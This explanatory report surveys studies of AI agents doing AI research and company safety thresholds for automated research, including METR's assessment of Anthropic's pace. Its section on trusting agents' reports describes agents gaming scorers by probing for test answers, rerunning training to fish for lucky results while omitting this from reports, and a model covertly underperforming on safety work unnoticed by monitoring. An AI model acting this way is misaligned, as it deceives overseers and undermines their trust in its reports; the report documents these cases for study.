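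In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people directed the AI on a similar task. They had eight hours to speed up a program that gives a model some extra training, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had AI, the design avoids the problem of developers leaving out of a study the tasks they would hate to do by hand. But the pilot covers only one task, and it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

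Reproducing published research is similarly well defined. In a test called CORE-Bench, a model is given the code and data behind a paper and has to rerun the analysis and confirm the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. In all these tests, someone else had already decided that the program was worth speeding up or the paper worth reproducing, so a high score is little evidence of whether a model could make that decision.

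### Finding a better training method

Other experiments fix how results are scored but leave the method open. The best known concerns a problem that may arise if AI systems become more capable than people. People would then have to train these systems using judgments worse than the systems' own. Researchers study a small version of this problem, in which a weak model labels a set of examples, some of them wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to perform nearly as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

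The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% right after learning from correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The strong model had to tell which of two chatbot replies was better. The agents came up with ideas, tested them and posted their findings to a shared forum. They recovered 97% of the gap in five days, working 800 combined hours at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had recovered 23% after spending seven days tuning four published methods. With the invented numbers above, the agents would have brought the strong model to 79.4% and the researchers would have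 brought it to 64.6%.

The agents had several advantages. They could invent methods while the researchers were tuning existing ones, and they worked far more hours. They could also submit an unlimited number of answers for scoring, so some of their success may come from fitting their answers to the test.

Wen and colleagues then tested whether two of the agents' ideas carried over to math and coding questions. The best idea worked on both, while the other worked on math but failed on code. They also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. It had recovered 78% of the gap in the original test, but here it improved the result by only half a point, which could easily have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied it badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model to state its preferences. The study is evidence that agents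 can solve the small version of the problem, but it leaves open how much that helps at full scale.

### Ten problems and 28 researchers

A later study covered many more problems and had stricter safeguards on scoring. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten kinds of bad behavior in small models that anyone can download, including agreeing with users' mistakes to flatter them, lying under pressure, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each behavior, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to fix it by retraining the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents weren't allowed to use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

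A separate program scored each method on three to five tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's math, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. It combined the test results using a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, so the agents couldn't do well by mastering a single test. A method that fixes 90% of the problem on one test and 10% on another gets only 30%, and a method that makes no progress on one test gets zero.

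On all ten problems, the leading method also helped on a test the agents didn't know about. The methods the researchers picked for further testing kept working on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. This is better evidence of real improvement than the earlier study had, although even the largest of these models were small by AI companies' standards.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in the field, to propose their own methods in up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

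However, the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 methods, and they could use each method's result to improve the next. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both made progress and passed the check for damage to other abilities. The researchers might have fixed many of the failed ideas in an afternoon if they could have run experiments and seen what went wrong, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The experiment can't show whether agents have better ideas than people, but it does show that inexpensive experiments and fast revision can beat an expert's first attempt.

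A smaller trial at the end of the study came closest to AI improving its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours, and the best result scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, with full alignment training, scored 72%. The two scores aren't directly comparable because Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for this audit, and the audit covers only those ten problems.

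### Do the agents need directions?

The two studies came to different conclusions about whether a person should suggest where to look. Wen and colleagues found that their agents improved faster and ended with better results when each started with a different broad research direction. Without these directions, most agents settled on a few approaches, such as having a model train on its own answers. Giving the agents a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance made results worse, because many of the ideas sounded sensible but did not work.

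Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which agents started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Having similar ideas didn't seem to hurt the agents' results. Of the methods they tried for reducing flattery, 98% were versions of the same approach, yet their scores kept rising.

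Some of the difference may come from the newer model, and some from the problems. All of Chen's agents also began by reading a survey of earlier research, written by other agents. In a single trial without the survey, the best method's score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Agents that start with a summary of what people have learned get a lot of human guidance, even if nobody gives them an idea. People had also chosen the ten problems and tests that measured progress on them fairly well, and neither study asked agents to do that.

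### Inventing a method that people had already found

Chen's agents began with models that had plenty of room to improve. In a test by Epoch AI, agents started with an already strong training method and had to invent a better one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared the agents' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method humans had recently discovered in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO was too new for the two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to have seen it in training. Each model got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

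Neither model came close to matching the gain from SDPO. By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower, and some of its gain came from repeating runs. Epoch AI corrected for both and put the figure at 15%. Most of that remaining improvement seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5 reached 2%, which amounts to no improvement.

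Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, and these had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra even searched the code it was given for the method's name. It got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO, but fell short of the original paper's result. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build the method, but gave up after several failed experiments. Agents can therefore struggle to carry out a good idea even when they don't have to think of it, so the practical side of research may still limit them as well as a lack of ideas.

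The standard was high because Epoch AI picked SDPO, a success, from a literature that mostly doesn't record failures. Many researchers with 3,000 hours of chip time would also fail to invent something as good, and no group of people attempted the same task for comparison. The test also covered only one discovery. It shows that two leading models of mid-2026 failed to match a particular piece of good human research, but not how far below a typical researcher they were.

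### Writing a whole paper

Research papers have no built-in score for an AI to improve, so some developers have tested AI-written papers by submitting them to conferences, and a few have done well. For example, the developers of a system called AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a workshop in 2025, and one scored high enough for acceptance. But in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider this weak evidence. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

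Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked original authors to grade the results. One question was how the personalities that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for its own running costs, more money for experiments, and full internet access.

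On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand."

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one bug in the software that ran them. Most colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The reviewers also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to the ones they had started with themselves.

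When those ideas failed, the agents stopped exploring too early. The agent studying personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours. It had 110 hours left, but instead of looking for a seventh, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. A reviewer called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful tests.

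The agents could have another copy of the model review their drafts, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, such as that the examples looked hand-picked. But it listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and claiming less. Neither agent started over, though both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

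The grading had an obvious weakness, since the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. Several of the researchers who ran the study acknowledge that they were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. They published their logs and reviews so that others could check them. They also reran the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, in case their software had been the problem. That agent made most of the same mistakes, but it ran out of money in two days, whereas the earlier agents had left money unspent.

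Two papers can't establish how often agents fail at open-ended research, and newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. The same limits may have held it back in Epoch AI's test. It is also unclear how much this kind of research matters for building better models. In AI as Normal Technology's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of Kirgis's team accept that agents could speed up work with a clear measure of success, such as making models more efficient, but doubt that this alone would produce explosive progress.

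### Ordinary work at a research group

Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, which are less ambitious than a conference paper and closer to everyday research. The first round had 11 tasks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Models had to find the relevant background and use ordinary tools, as an employee would. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average score of 65%.

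In November, Hong reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, the top score for an Anthropic model rose 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's didn't improve. The two models are almost equal on Epoch AI's index of test scores, so the index didn't reflect a large difference in how useful they were for this work.

As with the two conference papers, the weaknesses were in judgment. On research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt, and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. A model that can't tell which of two pieces is better will have difficulty improving its own draft, even over many revisions.

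No model met the standard for employees, but two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor in analyzing a data center. An average of 82% could mean either that a person needs ten minutes to finish the job or that the central claim is wrong. Epoch AI also doesn't build leading models, so its tasks are only a rough guide to research at a company like Anthropic.

### Choosing what to try next

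To test judgment more directly, Anthropic looked at records of its researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that delayed the solution, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview won 64% of the time.

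Those moments are in the test because the researcher made a poor choice. When Anthropic ran the same comparison on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

Combining the two results gives a rough estimate. If researchers take a wrong turn at one decision in five, a model that has the better idea at 64% of those decisions and 20% of the rest would have the better idea about 29% of the time overall. It would have the better idea at least half the time only if the researchers went wrong at more than two-thirds of their decisions. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how often Anthropic's researchers go wrong. But it suggests that in early 2026 the models were more useful as a second opinion for someone who was stuck than as a replacement for that person's judgment.

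The gain from 51% to 64% is about 17 of the 129 moments, which is probably not just luck, although a Claude model was judging other Claude models. The test also measures how well a model picks the next step in a project that someone had already chosen. A model could be good at deciding which setting to check after a crash but bad at judging whether the training run was worth starting.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) comes closer to that larger question. It asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and checked their answers against the views of experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a person. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model's score was barely distinguishable from chance. Wang (November 2026) then tested three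 newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. Two scored about the same as guessing, and one did worse.

If research taste were improving as fast as coding, newer models should have done clearly better than older ones. With so few pairs, though, the test could miss a modest improvement. It also treats the experts' opinion as the right answer, even though experts agree with each other only some of the time and nobody carried out all the proposals to see which ones succeeded.

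One report points the other way. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project mentioned preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research that put Claude Opus 5 level with "expert humans" in research taste. The full evaluation hadn't been published yet, so outsiders couldn't check who the experts were or what they had to do. The result applied only to tasks with verifiable answers, which may be why it looks so different from TASTE's. A model can practice predicting which of two experiments will score higher because the experiment eventually gives the answer, but deciding which of two research programs deserves the next year of someone's time rarely produces such clear feedback.

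Wen and colleagues question how much taste matters. They argue that if we judge taste only by results, trying many different ideas might work just as well as choosing good ones. Their agents succeeded with several ideas that the researchers had expected to fail. The argument is plausible when a trial takes 30 minutes on one chip, as in Chen's study, but much less so when an experiment uses thousands of chips for a week, because a company can't afford 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also see this difficulty, and note that some kinds of bad behavior may appear only when an agent has been working for days. They suggest training models to predict which experiments will succeed before anyone runs them.

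### Can people trust what the agents report?

Agents can use a score to measure their progress, but they can also cheat to raise it. In the study of weak and strong models, agents worked out the answers to test questions from the scoring system. An agent would change its answer to one question, leave the rest alone, and submit again. If the score went up, the new answer was right. Agents used this trick on the questions they were least sure of. On coding problems, where they were supposed to learn from the weak model's labels, they ran the programs instead to see which ones worked. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked them, the agents found new ones.

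Chen and colleagues monitored for cheating from the start and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and none produced a method that the study reported. The researchers warn that their agents did little to avoid detection, so the low rate may not hold for a model that pursues a high score more aggressively.

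In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look good, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model being trained). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, which uses up some of the time automation is supposed to save.

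The agents that wrote conference papers were more honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or distorted results to make a better story. If anything, they gave up attractive claims too readily. In five cases a helper agent misreported a result, but the main agent, which was told to check its helpers' work, caught the error each time. These agents may have had much less reason to cheat because they had no single number to maximize. These findings don't show that open-ended research is safer to hand over, though, because cheating there would also be harder to recognize.

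An agent can also do poor work on purpose. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) compared coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the task was meant to make models more capable, and about 10% when it was meant to make them safer. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. Astra seems to have had ethical objections to some of the safety work, but it didn't refuse or tell anyone that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitoring usually didn't detect this.

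## Which thresholds do AI companies' safety policies set, and has one been crossed?

Several AI companies have written milestones for automated research into their safety policies. A company that reaches one must, for example, tighten security, publish an analysis of the risks or halt development. The companies worry that automated research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner than anyone can prepare for it. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, though outsiders can check only part of the evidence.

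### Anthropic's two tests

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 sets a threshold for automated research. Anthropic crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research.

Anthropic's pace test has four conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That progress must also be twice as fast as the best rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to speed progress up even more if it continues.

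Anthropic explains "twice the rate" with an example. In a normal year, a company might triple its training compute and find methods that make each unit of compute three times as useful, which together have the effect of nine times as much compute. A company progressing at twice that rate would make two normal years' gain, a factor of 81, in one year. If its compute still only tripled, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of improvement in methods.

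In July, Anthropic also decided that AI wouldn't meet the threshold by merely keeping progress from slowing down. If progress would otherwise have fallen to half its old pace and AI restored it, AI would in one sense have doubled the pace. Anthropic wouldn't count this, because whatever was slowing progress might keep canceling out AI's help. The company wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

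### What the threshold used to be

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help, but none for AI research. The company added an AI research threshold in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025, according to its list of changes to the policy. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the growth in effective compute, the quantity in the example above.

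Anthropic's lower, entry-level threshold resembled OpenAI's research intern but was stricter, because OpenAI's intern works under human direction. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold. The company added that this was becoming hard to establish with confidence and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold.

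The rewritten policy set the threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would be far easier. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of AI progress.

The consequences of reaching a threshold also changed. According to Semafor, the old policy committed the company to stop training unless it could be certain of safety. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to keep such a promise alone "if competitors are blazing ahead."

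Anthropic now lists measures it plans to take at the threshold regardless of what its competitors do. It will run ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for suspicious behavior by people or models. It will also assess its models' behavior systematically and report the findings, with a review by at least one independent expert. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security strong enough to stop well-funded states and controls that bind even a company's chief executive, but it does not promise to meet those standards by itself.

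Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. If it has a model past the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained these risks, Anthropic must match their safety before continuing development. Neither commitment applies in a close race with a careless competitor, though Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

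### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The Critical threshold is reached if a model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if AI lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and OpenAI sustains that pace for several months.

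The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate thresholds for accelerating and automating AI research. A model reaches the acceleration threshold once people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. It reaches the automation threshold if it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

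| Threshold | What has to happen | Ability or pace? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as an engineer assigned to each researcher | Ability to help people | Strong security |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or progress is five times as fast as in 2024 | Either | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has sped up progress substantially, for example twofold | Pace | Tighter security and a safety review |
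| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could replace any team that improves AI | Ability | Still tighter security and a safety review |
| Anthropic, replacement | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers | Ability | Logging, security projects and reviewed risk reports; delay in some cases |
| Anthropic, pace | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Pace | The same |

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies use a doubling of pace in their thresholds, while OpenAI's uses a fivefold increase. Each company also measures the increase against a different period, so the same pace may count as a doubling under one policy but not under another.

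### Ability or pace

A company can in principle test a model's abilities before giving it much responsibility, but a threshold for full automation can come too late. In May 2026, METR objected that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the danger that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

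A threshold based on the pace of progress covers partial automation, but a company needs results from several models to tell a new trend from one unusually good release. By then it has been using those models for months. Anthropic avoids some of this delay by counting expected progress as well as observed progress, so whether the threshold has been crossed depends partly on a forecast. A company also has to work out why progress sped up, which a test of ability doesn't require.

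### Eleven weeks of access

METR's assessment of November 5 is the best outside evidence on Anthropic's pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed employees and reviewed test results, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), though Anthropic did give it free use of its models.

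METR learned when each internal model became available to most employees. It could use those dates to put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones and measure progress that outsiders could not see. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic could refuse individual data requests. On October 15, near the end of the project, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would get "employee-like access" for its risk assessments.

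The arrangement had some awkward features. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing the redactions.

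METR could list the kinds of evidence that Anthropic redacted, but not reveal the contents. The list includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it had the right to disclose when a finding depended on redacted evidence. The public can therefore see what kinds of evidence are missing but has to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

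### How much faster?

METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the central estimate, the company made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two years at its earlier pace. Mowshowitz points out that the figure was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document, before the calculation included the newest internal models.

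The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choices METR made in building the index, which matter more. For example, one new model might raise the share of problems solved from 40% to 60%, and the next from 60% to 80%. Whether these are equal steps depends on how much harder the remaining problems are, which nobody knows exactly. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is wide because it depends on assumptions of this kind.

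The lower estimate of 1.4, which includes models from other developers, is outside the confidence interval. One explanation METR offers is that the index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models. Part of the later rise would then be a correction, and the true acceleration would be smaller than 1.9. METR's other explanation is that other companies may tailor their models more closely to the tests, which would be compatible with a real doubling at Anthropic.

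Models are approaching the maximum score on many of the tests, so the index has to rely on fewer and harder problems. METR is also unsure how far progress on such tests carries over to other work.

The measured acceleration also depends on the comparison period. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, and thinks Anthropic may have been unusually slow during part of the earlier period. The pace test uses the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI, which could be higher than the average METR used. If Anthropic's best stretch was 20% faster than that average, a 1.9-fold acceleration would fall to about 1.6-fold.

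METR considered the redacted evidence as well as the index. Most of the team settled on a figure of about 2, though they would not have been surprised by one near 1.3 or near 3. The agreement with the index is reassuring, but readers can't tell how much the redacted evidence added.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

Faster progress is not proof that AI is automating research, because a single new approach to training can evidently speed up progress too. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on several measures that seems to have begun in 2024 with the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

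METR examined Anthropic's records and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train its models had not caused the acceleration. It could not rule out other explanations as confidently. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

METR concluded that factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Its estimate of about 80% for AI's share is subjective and applies to October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause. Cotra writes that Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the project and did not see the unredacted version.

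The 80% is a share of the increase in pace. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic's pace without it would be 1.2. So AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which agrees with the AI Futures Project's reading of the same assessment.

This matters for Anthropic's pace test, which requires progress to be twice as fast as its best earlier rate and, on what I think is the most natural reading, also twice as fast as Anthropic would expect now without AI. METR's central figures meet the first requirement, assuming its comparison period was fair, but not the second. The figures are so uncertain, though, that progress could easily be more than twice as fast as it would be without AI. If it had tripled and AI was again responsible for 80% of the increase, it would be about 2.1 times as fast.

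### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's August risk report covered models the company had by July 15. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low." One model in the report, called Model 2, appeared more powerful than Mythos, and Anthropic did not plan to release it.

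Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but its private central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR itself calculated a speedup of 1.97x and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two." In its review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, though it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

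At the beginning of November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to disclose its risks to investors. In its securities filing, as quoted by Cotra, the company stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment a few days later, and on November 6 Cotra argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She read the assessment as showing a doubled pace over the past year, with AI as the main reason the pace was still high. In her view, this met the policy's requirements for both speed and cause.

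Her case is reasonable but depends on some generous readings. She describes the earlier period as the previous twelve months, while METR used the nineteen months from March 2024. She also treats the central estimate as enough, although METR's range extends down to 1.3. The policy requires AI to be a plausible cause of the doubling in progress, but doesn't specify how confident Anthropic has to be that progress has doubled.

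On November 10, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." Either observation or expectation is enough under the policy, so Anthropic and Cotra now agree that the company has met the threshold. They still disagree about whether the doubling had already happened.

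Outsiders can at least check a claim of an observed doubling against public test scores, but a claim of an expected doubling depends on forecasts for unreleased models. METR saw some of these forecasts but could not publish them. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on commercial grounds.

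Crossing the threshold does not force Anthropic to stop, because OpenAI's best models are close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that no competitor will soon reach the same point. Its most definite new duty is to get an external review whenever a risk report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the danger.

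Anthropic applies this duty to models that cross the threshold, but the pace test measures the company's progress, not any one model. If Anthropic met the test because of what it expects from future models, it is unclear whether any current model counts. Anthropic could settle this by naming the models it considers to have crossed the threshold.

### Why a doubled pace is not full automation

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested to them such contributions might come soon. Anthropic would not yet meet its own replacement test, even if progress has doubled.

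The people may be getting a lot of help, though. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace takes a four- to ninefold speed-up in research labor, but that covers only the start of the acceleration. When a company uses up the easy ideas sooner, each further improvement takes more work. Allowing for this, she estimates that Anthropic now needs a speed-up of around tenfold, with a wide margin of error.

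Under Kwa's formula for automated tasks, a tenfold gain means AI does 90% of the work. People do the rest, which may include choosing which large training run to start or noticing that a promising result is wrong. Research could stop without that work.

The twelvefold average from the staff polls fits Cotra's figure, but the fortyfold gain that Anthropic implied in the spring does not. Either research depends less on other inputs than Anthropic had thought, or at least one of the numbers is wrong. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR examined.

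## Why would automated coding not automate research at once?

A company whose AI did all the coding would still need people to decide which experiments to run and chips to run them on. If either those people or the chips were scarce enough, models would improve only a little faster, however quickly the AI wrote code. Forecasters disagree about how scarce they are, so they also disagree about whether automated coding would bring a modest speed-up or a runaway one.

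### The half that stays slow

Amdahl's law gives the simplest estimate. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time, so p is 0.5, and AI makes coding eight times as fast. A ten-hour job then takes five hours of other work and about 38 minutes of coding, so the researcher is 1.78 times as fast. If coding took no time, the job would still take five hours, and the researcher would be twice as fast. A superhuman coder would therefore add little to the benefit of the first eightfold improvement.

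Amdahl's law applies here only if each project needs as much code as before. In that case, a researcher who finishes 1.78 times as many projects also writes 1.78 times as much code, and code output could never more than double. But Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code as they used to, so either they have changed what they do or much of the new code is unnecessary.

### What people do with cheap code

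When code becomes easier to produce, people find new uses for it. A researcher who would once have tested one version of an idea by hand can ask AI for ten, and for a better way of displaying the results. In July 2026, Kwa tried to estimate how much more research Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies, assuming that AI helps only with coding.

Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, researchers who spend half their time coding and produce eight times as much code raise the value of their work by a factor of √8, or 2.83. This is well above the 1.78 given by Amdahl's law, because the researchers use the hours they save to write additional useful code.

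The Cobb-Douglas model assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1, where σ measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of thinking. At σ = 0, extra code is useless without more of the other work. Above 1, code is a good substitute for that work. Kwa calculated the effect of an eightfold rise in code at different values of σ.

| σ | How much faster coding must be, per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in research value |
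|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people move out of coding. An eightfold rise in output then requires a very large speed-up, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, people move into coding and a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects cancel almost exactly when output rises about 7.4-fold, so the column's stability is partly a coincidence.

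Kwa thinks coding has become less than 23 times as fast and Anthropic's staff still spend more than 17% of their time on it. That would put σ above 0.5 and rule out the strict bottleneck in Amdahl's law. Anthropic could let others check this by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

All these figures are calculated as if a new line of code were worth as much as an old one. If AI speeds up important code much less than throwaway code, the gain in value falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines for the same task. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers' finished changes were somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.83 and the same allowance for throwaway code, the gain falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

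Kwa estimates that research value would rise about 2.5-fold. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought this estimate relied too much on a single measure. He suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code as before. Research value would then rise only 1.6-fold under the Cobb-Douglas formula. Anthropic says that its line count overstates the gain, so Rush's lower figure deserves as much weight as Kwa's.

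Experiments also need compute, so by Greenblatt's rough rule, even if researchers worked the full 2.83 times as fast, research would speed up only 1.77-fold. To double the pace of research, they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast, which Kwa thinks would require AI to do more than 90% of the coding.

### More researchers, same chips

To see how a shortage of compute could hold back unlimited AI labor, economists use a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

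Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

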